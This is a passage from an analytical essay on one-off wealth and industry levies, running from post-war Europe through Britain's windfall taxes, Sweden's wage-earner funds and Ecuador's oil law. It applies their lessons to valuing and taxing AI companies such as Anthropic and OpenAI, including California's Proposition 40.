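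Owners had up to 30 years to pay. On a fortune of 100,000 marks, the bill was 50,000 marks, or about 1,700 a year before interest, so a business could usually pay it from profits. The *Reichsnotopfer* had offered a similar schedule in 1919, but this time the currency kept most of its value. The economy also grew quickly, which made the fixed instalments easier to pay. According to Brassac, receipts averaged 2.2% of national income a year in the 1950s, 0.9% in the 1960s and 0.3% in the 1970s.

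To the people who paid it, this levy felt much like a 1.7% annual wealth tax, except that a factory owner who doubled the business in the 1950s owed nothing extra.

The levy was also expected, since an interim version began in 1949 and politicians argued over the final one for years. O'Donovan finds no notable capital flight, although in theory such a long debate should have given owners time to escape. The valuation date had already passed, and exchange controls made it hard to move capital abroad. He thinks the debate may even have helped, because it produced compromises that taxpayers accepted, and that reserving the money for a stated purpose made a repeat seem less likely.

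### France's National Solidarity Levy

France's levy was much smaller. One part taxed wealth held on 4 June 1945 at 3% to 20%, and another taxed wartime enrichment at 5% to 100%. The higher rates applied only to very large fortunes, and a finance ministry study expected just 71 people to reach the 20% band. A single person with a million francs, about eight times the average wealth per adult, owed 29,000 francs (2.9%) on the wealth part before deductions.

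French officials valued property as of 4 June under the existing inheritance tax rules. For shares listed on a stock exchange, they used that day's price. For unlisted shares, they at first accepted the owners' estimates, which were usually just the shares' nominal value. In April 1947 they switched to a formula and set up a central office to check the results. By mid-1949 inspectors had recorded about 111,000 corrections to unlisted shares and similar assets, worth 50 billion francs, and more than half a million to property and businesses, worth 105 billion. These figures include some late declarations that taxpayers made without prompting, so they overstate what the inspectors found.

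By Brassac's count, 2.4 million households, about 15% of the total, filed returns. They declared about 2,700 billion francs, or 85% of what later economists estimated to be all private wealth in France. The two totals don't cover exactly the same assets, but they are close enough to suggest that the tax office found most of the wealth it was looking for. This cost about 1 billion francs, and the information later helped the office collect income and inheritance taxes.

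The levy raised about 130 billion francs, or 12% of national income in 1945. But prices were rising by about 50% a year, so 100 francs paid two years late bought only what 44 francs would have bought at the start. Parliament halved the time between instalments in February 1946 and added a 25% surcharge in 1947, but the payments still lost much of their value before they arrived. The total was only 3.2% of average national income in the years when people made most of their payments.

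Brassac also sampled about 2,300 of the 210,000 returns filed in Paris, with extra ones from the richest districts. Among sampled Parisians in the top 0.01% of the French income distribution, the typical person owed 1.15 times a year's income, or 13% of their wealth. The wealth part alone came to about 7% of wealth, and people could pay it in instalments. He concludes that it worked more like a surcharge on income than a tax that broke up fortunes. Even if everyone had paid at once and the whole country had resembled Paris, the richest tenth's share of wealth would have fallen only from 70% to 67.7%.

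A wealth levy can also reach people whom an income tax misses. A fifth of the wealthiest tenth of Parisians in the sample owed the wealth levy but reported no taxable income. The enrichment levy was less successful. The people who paid most of it were not the wealthiest, and contemporaries believed that many war profiteers had escaped it.

Contemporary accounts describe no wave of forced sales and no clear effect on saving, credit, asset prices or production. They are weak evidence about the effects of a larger levy, because the wealth part took an average of only 3.7% of declared wealth.

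### Companies that paid in shares

The French levy also applied to companies. Those with shares listed on a French exchange and a share capital above 5 million francs owed a flat 5%, and could pay in government bonds or in their own shares, including new ones issued for the purpose. Of the 15.4 billion francs they paid, a little more than half came in shares. The government created a state investment company, the *Société nationale d'investissement*, to manage these shares and avoid having to sell them all at once. In Belgium, companies apparently had to pay in shares.

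To avoid taxing the same wealth twice, once through the company and again through its owners, France let shareholders subtract 5% of the value of their shares in taxed companies from their own tax bills. Someone with a million francs of such shares could deduct 50,000 francs. The deduction also gave people a reason to declare shares they might otherwise have hidden.

These cases show that a government can collect a levy in shares and keep them, as Senator Sanders's bill proposes. They are weaker evidence of the bill's effects, because it would take a fraction of each company ten times as large, usually enough to control it.

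### Whether the later cases overturn the verdict

Brassac calls the French levy fairly successful, largely because it raised about what the government expected, but that argument is weaker than it looks. Officials first hoped for 120 to 130 billion francs from a plan that would also have taxed smaller fortunes. In a 1949 thesis on the levy, Jean Guérin estimated that the wealth part of the final version should have raised 90 to 100 billion. Brassac compares this estimate with the 96 billion raised by the wealth and enrichment parts combined, but the wealth part alone raised 76 billion. Officials had also made their forecasts in 1945 francs, which were worth far more than the francs they eventually received.

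France is also a weak counterexample to the claim that levies succeed only when democracy is suspended. A provisional government decreed the French levy in August 1945, two months before the first post-war election, after debate in an unelected consultative assembly.

West Germany is a better counterexample. Its elected parliament negotiated the levy over several years, and the levy raised far more than Japan's did in its first year. The Allies still held some powers there until 1955, and they had carried out the currency reform that fixed the valuation date, so occupation played a part. But West German politicians still had to go through the bargaining that Eichengreen expected to make a levy fail. Sovereign governments in the Netherlands and Belgium also raised substantial sums from their levies.

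Wealth levies can also fail under undemocratic governments. In 1945 Poland's communist authorities taxed wartime gains at up to 75%, after a harsh exchange of banknotes. Kędrzyński finds that the tax supplied less than 1% of the state's income each year from 1946 to 1949. Local offices failed to cooperate, and nobody settled how to value the assets.

The claim that only levies like Japan's succeed is too narrow. Eichengreen's account of why levies fail has held up better, because later levies succeeded where owners could not easily use a delay to move their money. His argument about reputation is harder to judge. O'Donovan reports that earlier surveys found no significant problem with governments' promises to levy only once. But Italy imposed levies after the First World War, in the late 1930s to pay for rearmament, and in 1947. Finland imposed them in 1941 and 1945, and Switzerland in 1940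 and 1945. Most of these repeat levies followed another war, so taxpayers may have learned to expect a new levy after a war more than to distrust governments' promises in general.

### Iceland, Ireland and Cyprus

No rich democracy has tried anything as large since, but three European countries introduced or attempted smaller levies after the financial crisis of 2008. Iceland taxed large fortunes from 2010 to 2014, at 1.25% at first and at higher rates later. The tax raised up to 0.5% of GDP a year while capital controls kept money in the country. Ireland took 0.6% a year of the assets in private pension funds from 2011 and raised almost €2.4 billion over five years. Savers could not easily withdraw their pensions early, and the funds paid the tax for them, so many people barely noticed it.

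Cyprus shows what can happen when a levy is large and immediate. In March 2013 its government agreed with international lenders to take 6.75% of bank deposits up to €100,000 and 9.9% of anything above that. It closed the banks to stop withdrawals, and parliament rejected the plan three days later. The replacement fell on large deposits at the two biggest banks, and the Bank of Cyprus eventually converted 47.5% of its uninsured deposits into shares. Rumours had reached depositors before the plan was announced, and deposits in Cyprus fell from about €80 billion to €70 billion between late 2012 and February 2013.

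Many firms lost the cash they needed to operate, and those that had saved most prudently lost the most. O'Donovan notes that the firms could not spread the cost over time. Some cut staff and investment, and others closed. The economy shrank by 6.6% that year, although the banking collapse would have done great damage anyway.

### Which conditions recur

The table compares the main post-war levies. The yields for Belgium, France, the Netherlands, West Germany and Italy (1947) are calculated by dividing each year's receipts by that year's national income and adding the results.

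| Levy | Delay before collection | Capital controls | Inflation | Valuation | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1919–20 | Months, then 10 to 20 years of instalments | Weak; foreign money left | High | Owners' declarations, with audits | Far below target |
| Germany, 1919 | Months, then instalments over 30 years or more | Weak; property left | Hyperinflation | Wealth at end of 1919; officials could not assess it all | About a fifth of target |
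| Czechoslovakia, 1920 | About eight months from census to law | Strong; deposits partly frozen | High before the levy | Census and bank records | 50–60% of target |
| Belgium, 1945 | Over a year | Strong; accounts blocked | Moderate | Wealth at the currency reform | 12% of national income |
| France, 1945 | About a year | Strong | About 50% a year | Inheritance-tax rules | 4% of national income |
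| Japan, 1946–47 | About a year | Strong; deposits frozen | Very high | Owners' figures; state could buy at that price | Over 10% of national income |
| Netherlands, 1946–47 | About a year | Strong; accounts blocked | Moderate | Wealth at start of 1947 | 22% of national income |
| Italy, 1947 | Months, then years of instalments | Strong | High at first | Wealth in March 1947 | 4% of national income |
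| West Germany, 1952 | Four years, with an interim levy after one | Strong | Low | Wealth at the currency reform | 29% of national income |

The four levies with the highest yields were all in countries that were or had recently been occupied, had replaced their currency and had restricted the movement of money abroad. Long instalments were less important than they seem. They made West Germany's 50% rate bearable, but the Dutch collected most of their levy in a single year, and in Weimar Germany long instalments gave inflation time to wipe out the debt. France and Italy also had closed borders and new administrative powers, but they collected much less because of inflation, generous deductions or both.

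An American levy on AI companies would have no occupying army to enforce it. The United States also lets investors move money abroad freely, and Congress would probably debate the tax for months. A levy on owners would therefore face the same conditions in which the levies of 1919 and 1920 failed. If the companies had to issue new shares instead, owners would gain less by moving, because their holdings would be diluted wherever they lived.

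Currency reform mattered mainly because it revealed what people owned on a fixed date. This is less necessary for AI companies, because they keep records of their shareholders and Anthropic's shares have a public price. There are also very few companies to assess, whereas France had to check 2.4 million returns. But the French tax office had the most trouble with unlisted shares, and any AI company that has not gone public would pose the same problem.

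Congress could let companies pay in instalments over many years, adjusted for inflation. That might suit a profitable company like Google, but it would be riskier for one whose value could halve in a year. O'Donovan points out that when the bill is fixed, the taxpayer bears the whole loss if the assets later fall in value. West German factories could usually pay from their profits, but OpenAI has no profits and would have to borrow the money or raise it from new investors.

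## One-off levies on particular companies and industries

Some governments have imposed one-off levies on a single industry instead of on wealth in general. In 1981, for example, Britain's Conservative chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, charged banks 2.5% of the money their customers held in current accounts that paid no interest. According to the Institute for Government, Howe expected this to raise £400 million, or about £3 billion in today's money. Britain did not tax banks' balance sheets again until 2011, after the financial crisis.

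Howe's levy resembled a capital levy because it taxed a stock of money rather than a year's profits. The better-known levies on single industries mostly tax profits or revenue, so they are less useful for learning how to value a company. But they show how companies react when a government singles them out and promises that the charge is temporary.

### Britain's windfall tax of 1997

Conservative governments sold Britain's telephone, gas, electricity, water and airport companies to private investors in the 1980s and 1990s. Many of these companies then made large profits, and the Labour Party argued that the state had sold them too cheaply and regulated them too loosely. Two months after Labour won the May 1997 election, its chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced a one-off tax on more than thirty companies to pay for social programmes, mainly to help unemployed people find work.

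Under the *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* (1997), a company's windfall was nine times its average annual profit in its first years after privatisation (usually four), minus its value when the state sold it. The tax was 23% of the difference:

tax = 23% × (9 × average annual profit − sale value).

Suppose the state sold a company for £1 billion and the company then earned £200 million a year. Nine times its annual profit is £1.8 billion, so the windfall is £800 million and the tax is £184 million. A company that had sold for at least nine times its later annual profit owed nothing.

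Although it is written as a charge on value, the tax also works as a tax on past profits. Over a four-year period, the formula gives the same result as a tax of about 52% on total profits above 11% of the sale price per year. The company in the example earned £800 million over four years, £356 million more than that threshold, and 52% of the excess is again about £184 million. The US Supreme Court relied on this equivalence in *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner* (2013), when it let an American owner of a British electricity company credit the tax against its US tax bill.

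The choice of multiple made a large difference to the bill. With eight instead of nine, the same company would have owed £138 million. The Independent's *Budget '97* (1997) reported that nine was close to the lowest average ratio of share price to profit among the companies over the period, and that at privatisation the ratio had ranged from 5 for water companies to 11 for British Telecom. Simon Flowers, an analyst at NatWest Markets, complained that the formula did not distinguish companies the state had sold cheaply from those that had become more efficient. The size of the windfall is also uncertain. Antoniou, Barr and Priestley (2000), in *Abnormal Stock Returns and Public Policy*, found that whether the utilities' shares had earned abnormal returns at all depended on the assumptions made in the analysis.

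Brown wanted to raise £5.2 billion from the windfall tax. The Oil & Gas Journal's *UK utilities hit by 'windfall' taxation plan* puts the electricity companies' share at £2.1 billion and the water companies' at £1.65 billion. The companies paid in two instalments, in December 1997 and December 1998, and the tax raised about what Brown had planned. Few of the wealth levies after the world wars came so close to their targets. The government already had audited accounts for each company, and the companies had steady profits to pay from.

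Many of the investors who had gained from the cheap sales no longer owned the shares, and Chennells notes in *The windfall tax* that a tax on the companies does not directly reach them. Oxera says in *25 years in regulation* (2018) that other companies, many of them American, bought 13 of the 14 regional electricity companies within two years. Buyers who expected the tax could offer less for the shares, in which case the sellers bore part of it.

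*Sparks and taxes*, published in The Spectator in March 1997, noted that an American bidder was ready to pay £1.5 billion for Yorkshire Electricity despite the prospect of the tax. *Earnings management in response to a windfall-tax*, a Lancaster University study, found that the water companies did not use accounting choices to reduce their reported profits in the year before the 1992 or 1997 election, and may have increased them.

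The effect on later investment is less clear. Brown told Parliament that the companies could pay without any impact on investment (Hansard, 1997), but this was a prediction from the minister who imposed the tax. Movements in the utilities' shares after the election do not isolate the effect of the tax, because the new government was also considering changes to how it regulated them, which is the subject of *The impact of policy uncertainty on regulated companies*. Water and electricity companies also had little freedom to stop investing, even if their owners were angry, because regulators set their prices and expected them to maintain their networks.

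Britain has not repeated the tax. Chennells argued that a one-off tax on past profits should be efficient if people believe it is one-off. People had good reason to believe it in this case, because the justification for the tax was that the state had sold these companies too cheaply, and that could not happen again unless the state bought them back and resold them.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

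In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main trade union confederation, proposed gradually transferring company ownership to workers. Swedish unions bargained for equal pay for equal work across the economy. This held wages down at the most profitable companies, whose shareholders kept the extra profit. Meidner wanted that profit to go to employees as a group, without raising wages at those companies or taking cash they needed for investment.

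Under the plan, each larger company would issue new shares worth 20% of its annual profit to union-controlled funds, which could not sell them. A company worth 1,000 million kronor that made 100 million would issue shares worth 20 million, or 2% of its existing value. If it did this every year and the funds bought no other shares, they would own half the company after about 35 years, or about 18 years at twice the profit rate. The plan was an annual tax on profits rather than a one-time levy, but it would eventually have transferred as much ownership as the 50% levy in the Senate bill.

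The union confederation adopted the plan in 1976. The Social Democrats, its political allies, lost power that autumn after more than forty years in government, partly because of the plan and partly because of a dispute over nuclear energy. After they returned to office in 1982, they enacted a much weaker version. On 4 October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm. During the parliamentary debate that December, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rhyme that called the funds "crap".

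Sweden's 1983 law set up five regional funds. Companies financed them in cash, through a 20% tax on inflation-adjusted profits above an allowance and a small payroll charge, and the funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. The funds received no new money after 1990, and by then they held only a few percent of the Swedish stock market. The centre-right government elected in 1991 abolished them and gave much of their money to new research foundations.

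Critics often blame the funds for driving Sweden's best companies abroad, but rich owners had other reasons to leave. Sweden taxed wealth and inheritances, and its top rates of income tax exceeded 80%. Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA and the most famous Swedish business emigrant, left in 1973, two years before Meidner published his plan. The plan may have influenced later departures, since the unions were still campaigning for it when Tetra Pak, the packaging company, moved its headquarters to Switzerland in 1981. The Rausing brothers, whose family owned Tetra Pak, moved to Britain soon afterwards.

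Other evidence makes a large effect hard to establish. Volvo, Ericsson and Electrolux kept their headquarters in Sweden, and share prices in Stockholm rose several-fold during the 1980s. A large devaluation in 1982 and a worldwide boom also raised share prices, so the rise does not show that the funds were harmless. Swedish companies invested much more abroad late in the decade, but by then Sweden was lifting its controls on moving money out, and companies wanted to be inside the European single market before it opened.

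Meidner's 1976 plan, which Sweden never adopted, would have threatened owners with the loss of control. The 1983 law imposed only a modest tax on them. If the funds drove anyone away, it was probably because they feared Meidner's version.

### Britain's Energy Profits Levy

Oil and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In May, Britain's Conservative government announced a 25% tax on profits from producing oil and gas in British waters, on top of a permanent 40%. It promised to end this tax, the Energy Profits Levy, by 31 December 2025. *Oil and gas revenues* (2025), from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, lists the changes since then.

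| Announced | Government | Levy rate | Total tax rate | Latest end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Conservative | 25% | 65% | December 2025 |
| November 2022 | Conservative | 35%, from January 2023 | 75% | March 2028 |
| March 2024 | Conservative | 35% | 75% | March 2029 |
| October 2024 | Labour | 38%, from November 2024 | 78% | March 2030 |

In less than two and a half years, governments of both main parties postponed the energy profits levy's end date by a total of more than four years. According to Tax Journal's *Spring Budget 2024 extension of energy profits levy* (2024), the government had reaffirmed the March 2028 date only a few months before postponing it. The Treasury still calls the levy "temporary" in *Energy Profits Levy* (2024), which sets out its increase to 38% and extension to 2030.

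In 2023 the government added a rule that ends the levy early if average oil and gas prices both stay below set thresholds for six months. This rule has held up better than the calendar dates. It depends on prices, which companies can check and the government doesn't control, much like Eichengreen's conditions for a contingent levy. But the government did not expect the rule to end the levy much before March 2028, according to Tax Journal's *New energy profits levy mechanism to support investment*.

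Prices had fallen by November 2025, but the government kept the levy (World Oil, *Windfall tax stays*, 2025). In March 2026 the OBR expected the price rule to end the levy in September 2027. War in the Middle East then pushed prices up again, and OGV Energy (2026) reported that the government had shelved plans to replace the levy early. In its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, the OBR expects the levy to last until September 2029 and to raise £9 billion between 2026–27 and 2030–31.

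In July 2026 the government published a draft law for a permanent levy of 35% on oil and gas revenue above set price thresholds, in addition to the industry's existing permanent 40% tax. According to the official notice, *Oil and Gas Levy* (2026), the new levy will begin the day after the temporary one ends. Companies can plan for it more easily because they know in advance which prices will trigger it. But ministers introduced the temporary levy in response to one emergency, and it has led to a permanent levy for all future emergencies.

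*Market-based oil spill (overs)*, a study of the levy announcements, found that the affected companies' shares lost 6.0% to 7.3% relative to the returns expected from the wider market's movements. The losses were largest among big and profitable companies.

Its effect on investment is harder to measure. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2024), forecasters assumed that capital spending would be 26% lower on average than they had expected in March, oil production 6.3% lower and gas production 9.2% lower. These assumptions also reflect uncertainty about drilling licences and court cases over new fields. Drilling Contractor (2026) reported that companies drilled no new exploration wells in British waters in 2025, for the first time in decades. The industry's lobby group, OEUK, blames policy rather than geology in its *Business Outlook Report 2026* (2026). But production has been falling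 since the early 2000s, long before the levy.

The high tax rate alone can't explain why oil companies invest so little in Britain, because Norway also taxes oil profits at 78%. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expected about $20 billion of investment in Norway in 2026 and less than $3.5 billion in Britain, Britain's lowest figure in real terms since the 1970s, according to OGV Energy's *Wood Mackenzie predicts significant decline in capital expenditure for UK North Sea*. Norway has more oil and gas left, which explains some of the gap. It has also kept its rate at 78% since the 1990s, while Britain's has risen twice since the levy began.

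Tax relief matters at least as much as the tax rate. Until November 2024, a company with enough taxable profit could recover about £91 of every £100 it invested through lower tax bills. Labour then abolished one of the allowances, and the figure fell to about £84. The company's own share of the cost rose from £9 to £16, while the share of profits it kept fell only from 25% to 22%. This helps explain why economists at the University of Aberdeen, in *Cuts to North Sea allowances could have greater impact*, expected the loss of allowances to reduce returns more than the higher rate would, and to reduce them most for small new fields.

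The levy's end date also matters. Suppose the company spends £100 now, recovers £84, and earns £150 from the field in the 2030s. If the levy has ended and only the permanent 40% tax remains, the company keeps £90 of those earnings. If a later government has extended the levy at its present rate, the company keeps £33, which may not be enough to justify putting in £16 and waiting many years for a return. Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, told Reuters that uncertainty about how long the levy would last made investment decisions harder, as quoted in Offshore Engineer's *Britain's Windfall Tax Risks North Sea Cash Flight, Output Drop, Industry Warns*.

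A company without other profits has to fund the whole £100 itself and wait for the relief. Aberdeen researchers had earlier concluded, Energy Voice reported, that for such companies the levy severely damaged small projects and significantly reduced the value of larger ones. The levy can therefore stop a new producer from investing even if an established one could tolerate it.

Industry statements need some caution, because companies that want a tax cut have reason to exaggerate what they would do in return. OEUK's analysts estimated that replacing the levy in 2026 instead of 2030 would increase tax receipts by £15.7 billion, which would require a great deal of extra investment. But companies might reasonably doubt that an early end would be permanent, because the government has already extended the levy past three end dates.

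### Ecuador's Law 42

Ecuador went much further than Britain. In the 1990s and early 2000s, foreign oil companies signed contracts under which they paid for exploration and wells and received a share of the oil they produced. Rising oil prices then increased their revenue, and in April 2006 Ecuador's congress passed Law 42, which gave the state at least half of the extra revenue. In October 2007 a new president, Rafael Correa, raised the state's share to 99%.

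The law gave the state a share of the difference between the current oil price and the price when a company signed its contract, adjusted for inflation. If the adjusted contract price was $25 a barrel and oil now sold for $100, the difference was $75. At 50%, the state took $37.50 and the company kept $62.50. At 99%, the state took $74.25 and the company kept $25.75. That could still cover the cost of running an existing well, so companies would keep pumping for a time, but they had little reason to drill new wells, however high the price went.

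Two of the companies, Perenco of France and Burlington Resources, a subsidiary of the American firm ConocoPhillips, stopped paying the government the full amount in 2008. Ecuador began seizing their oil in 2009, the companies suspended work, and the state took over the fields. Both companies brought claims under investment treaties, in which countries promise to protect each other's investors and let arbitrators settle disputes.

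The companies' challenges to the tax only partly succeeded. In *Burlington v. Ecuador* (2012), the tribunal decided that the takeover of the fields was an expropriation but that the tax was not, even at 99%, because Burlington had not shown that the tax had destroyed the value of its investment as a whole. The tribunal in *Perenco v. Ecuador* (2014) accepted the 50% rate but found that the 99% rate broke Ecuador's promise of fair and equitable treatment. The tribunal in *Murphy v. Ecuador* (2016) reached the same conclusion about both rates.

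Burlington won about $380 million from Ecuador in 2017 and Perenco about $449 million in 2019, though both owed the country some compensation for environmental damage. They had waited around a decade, and the president who raised the rate had left office before Perenco's award. Such awards may not do much to deter a politician who expects to leave office before the government has to pay.

Not all the other companies left. In 2010 Ecuador replaced the old contracts with ones that paid a fixed fee per barrel. Repsol of Spain and Eni of Italy accepted the new terms, while Petrobras of Brazil refused and gave up its fields. A company that has already drilled its wells may accept a bad contract rather than leave.

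### How AI companies differ

The fall in North Sea investment is a better guide to how AI companies might respond to a levy than the muted response of Britain's utilities in 1997. Water companies can't move their reservoirs, and their customers can't buy tap water from another country. An oil company can't move a field either, but it can spend next year's drilling budget in Norway. AI companies can move more easily than either. They can copy a trained model, their researchers can work in many countries, and they can rent computers abroad, although a large data centre takes years to replace. They also choose again where to spend money with each new model.

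Their value also lies mostly in profits they have not yet made. Brown could tax profits that the utilities had already reported, but the same formula would collect nothing from OpenAI, which is still losing money. Meidner's plan would also collect nothing until OpenAI became profitable. After that, the plan would work quickly. If a company's annual profits reached 40% of its value, the funds would own half of it in about nine years. A levy on today's share price would reach OpenAI sooner, but it would tax investors' expectations, which can't be checked against the company's accounts.

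If a levy led American laboratories to invest less than their Chinese rivals, the United States could also lose its lead in a technology it considers important to its security. Britain faces less of this risk with oil, because although lower production reduces jobs and tax revenue, it can import oil of the same quality. However, AI companies would find it harder to relocate than North Sea producers, which had another large oil province nearby with a stable tax system. Most of the leading AI companies' investors, engineers and suppliers of computing power are in the United States, so a modest levy might cost these companies less than moving.

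## Putting a value on an AI company and finding the cash to pay

An income tax office can add up a year's receipts, but a levy paid in money requires a figure for what a company was worth on a particular day. Schmidt notes in an Oxford working paper that wealth taxes usually require a new valuation every year. A one-time levy is cheaper to run because it requires only one, but there is no later valuation in which to correct a mistake, as there is with an annual tax.

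### Market prices

A listed company's value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Both numbers are harder to determine for Anthropic than they seem.

Anthropic's shares closed just above $97 on their first day, 19 November 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Five days later they closed at $81.91, below the $83 offer price, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. They rebounded on 30 November, as AiSeek (2026) reported in *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price. The table shows how much a 5% levy would take on each date, assuming the company has about 18 billion shares.

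| Valuation date | Share price | Company's value | 5% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97 | $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion |
| 24 November | $81.91 | $1.48 trillion | $74 billion |
| 30 November | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | $96 billion |
| 4 December | about $120 | $2.17 trillion | $108 billion |

Moving the valuation date by ten days, from 24 November to 4 December, adds $34 billion to the levy. A government could average the share price over several months instead, but by early December Anthropic had been listed for barely two weeks.

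The number of shares to count is also debatable. On the day the Associated Press valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put its value at just over $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports a value of $999.5 billion when the share price touched $75.61, which implies about 13 billion shares rather than 18 billion. The higher count probably includes shares that the company has promised to staff and others but not yet issued. A 5% levy would take about $65 billion on the lower count and $87.5 billion on the higher one, so the law would have to specify which count to use.

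These problems are small compared with valuing a company that has no share price. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate in *California Billionaires* that large holdings of listed shares make up about two-thirds of the wealth of California's billionaires. Most of the rest is stakes in private businesses.

### Private companies

The price at the last funding round is the obvious substitute for a market price, but it usually overstates what the company is worth. If new investors pay $1 billion for a tenth of a company, newspapers report that it is worth $10 billion. New investors usually get rights that the other shareholders lack, often including the right to take their money back first if someone buys the company. Suppose a buyer later pays only $2 billion. The new investors recover their $1 billion, and everyone else splits the other $1 billion, although they own 90% of the shares. Ordinary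 shares were therefore worth less than the new ones from the start, so the whole company was worth less than $10 billion.

William Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), using the investment terms of 135 American start-ups with reported values of at least $1 billion. They found that the reported values averaged 48% more than their own estimates of fair value. The error should be smaller for a company that investors think is very unlikely to fail, because the right to be repaid first matters only when the company does badly. A last-round price can also be too low if the company has grown since. OpenAI's $850 billion figure dates from June, and Anthropic's value rose by almost half in ten days.

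Accounting formulas avoid this dependence on investors' contracts. California's Proposition 40, which went to voters in November 2026, proposed a one-time 5% tax on residents worth at least $1 billion, and it includes such a formula. Its official proponent, Jimenez (2025), set out the rules in *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*. They start from book value, which is what a company's accounts show it owns minus what it owes:

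value = book value + 7.5 × average annual profit over three years.

A company with a book value of $10 billion and average profits of $2 billion is valued at $25 billion under this formula, and someone who owns a fifth of it owes tax on $5 billion. If the company has made losses on average, its profit counts as zero, so a laboratory like OpenAI would be valued only at its book value. To reach $850 billion from profits alone, it would need to earn about $113 billion a year.

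Three of the measure's drafters, Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske, had already discussed this weakness in *Solving the Valuation Challenge* (2023). They give the example of Uber, which in 2019 had negative earnings and debts larger than its assets but was worth over $50 billion on the stock market. They think a formula works reasonably well for simpler businesses, because it mostly does what an appraiser would do anyway.

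Formulas also treat similar AI companies differently. In *The Proposed California Billionaire Wealth Tax Produces Inequities and Adverse Incentives*, Ball and Sutherland point out that two firms that spend the same amount can have different book values, depending on whether they buy equipment or do research. A laboratory that spends $10 billion on its own data centre adds an asset to its accounts. One that spends $10 billion on researchers and rented computers may add almost nothing, even if it trains the better model. Ball and Sutherland also cite a survey in which only 68% of American private firms prepared standard accounts, but this should matter less for frontier laboratories, whose investors have billions of dollars at stake.

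An appraiser can take a company's prospects into account, but only by guessing at them. Even if everyone agreed that a laboratory would be worth $5 trillion in ten years, an appraiser who thought its investors needed a return of 10% a year would value it at $1.9 trillion today, while one who thought they needed 20% would value it at $0.8 trillion. A 5% levy would take $96 billion at the first valuation and $40 billion at the second. In practice, the appraisers would also disagree about the $5 trillion. Galle and colleagues add that rich taxpayers can spend more on such disputes than the government can, and that governments very often lose them.

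Owners could instead state the value themselves, as they did under Japan's levy of 1946–47, with the government free to buy at the stated price. Under a 5% levy, understating a company's value by $1 billion saves the owner $50 million but costs the owner $1 billion if the government buys. Owners therefore gain by understating if they think the chance of a purchase is below 5%. To deter understatement, the chance they expect must be at least as high as the levy's rate, so under a 50% levy they would have to believe a purchase was at least as likely as not.

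That threat is hard to make credible for a company as large as OpenAI. If its owners declared half of its June value, the government would need $425 billion to buy it, which is more than it expects to collect in corporate taxes this year. A right to buy only some of the shares would cost less but would be a weaker deterrent. Under a 5% levy, a right to buy 5% of the company works only if the owners are certain that the government will use it. Private buyers could make the threat more credible, but a rival or a foreign investor might be able to take over a laboratory against its owners' wishes.

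### California's rules and the dispute about votes

Proposition 40 combines several of these methods. It uses the market price for listed shares and the formula for private companies, but a company can't be valued below the figure implied by any funding round or other sale of its shares in the previous two years. For OpenAI, this would raise the valuation from the formula's very low figure to around $850 billion. An owner who thinks the result is much too high can submit an appraisal, but must support it with "clear and convincing evidence".

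Walczak objects in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent* that a two-year-old price may be out of date and that it reflects the new investors' special rights. Both objections are sound, but without such a floor, owners of the most valuable loss-making companies would pay almost nothing, so the rule probably reduces the total error for frontier laboratories.

The measure also ignores the discount that buyers usually demand for a small stake in a private company. They might pay only $80 million for 1% of a company worth $10 billion, because they couldn't control it or easily resell their shares. The owner would still be taxed on $100 million. Stout, a valuation firm, notes that this conflicts with the measure's general definition of value as what a willing buyer would pay. However, the rule stops owners from lowering their tax by splitting a large holding into small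 ones.

The most heated argument has been about founders whose shares carry extra votes. For any stake not covered by the rules for listed assets, the measure presumes that a person's ownership percentage is at least as high as their voting percentage. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.6% of Meta but controls 61% of the votes. A 5% tax on his actual stake, which was worth $215 billion in January 2026, would be about $11 billion. Walczak estimates that the tax could be $48 billion if the state used his share of the votes instead.

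Galle, Gamage and Shanske drafted the measure with the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a memo summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares of Publicly Traded Companies* (2026), the four call this a misreading. In an open letter quoted in OccupySF's *The architects of California’s wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*, the three law professors call it "simply false" that such shareholders would pay tax on more than the market value of their shares. They argue first that these shares count as publicly traded, and add that an owner could submit an appraisal if the state disagreed.

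Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, replies that nobody can trade the special shares on an exchange, because they turn into ordinary shares when their owner sells them. But Walczak accepts that the tax board might well adopt the drafters' reading. Stout thinks the case for that reading is strong where the special shares earn the same dividends as ordinary ones and convert into them freely. Even if the board rejects the drafters' reading, Walczak's $48 billion may be too high. Walczak applies the voting percentage to Meta's market value, whereas Stout reads the text as applying it to the value given by the accounting formula, which is usually lower for a company that investors expect to grow.

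The drafters' first argument doesn't help founders of private companies. In Stout's example, a founder has 10% of the shares and 55% of the votes. If the company is worth $100 billion, the founder's presumed stake is $55 billion and the tax is $2.75 billion, instead of the $500 million due on 10% of the company. The founder then needs an appraisal, which could be hard to get. If the appraiser values a stake at $4 billion and the tax board decides on $6 billion, the founder has underpaid by $100 million and could also owe a $40 million penalty. The board could also fine the appraiser up to $4 million. Stout reports early signs that some national valuation firms will refuse the work.

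### Finding the cash

At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, a 5% levy would be $87.5 billion. Its flotation, the largest in history, raised about $81 billion, over $6 billion less than the levy. Faisal reports that the company also raised $26 billion in a private sale of shares. Together the two sales would have covered the levy and left about $20 billion, less than half of the $42 billion that Anthropic lost in 2025, according to Tangermann.

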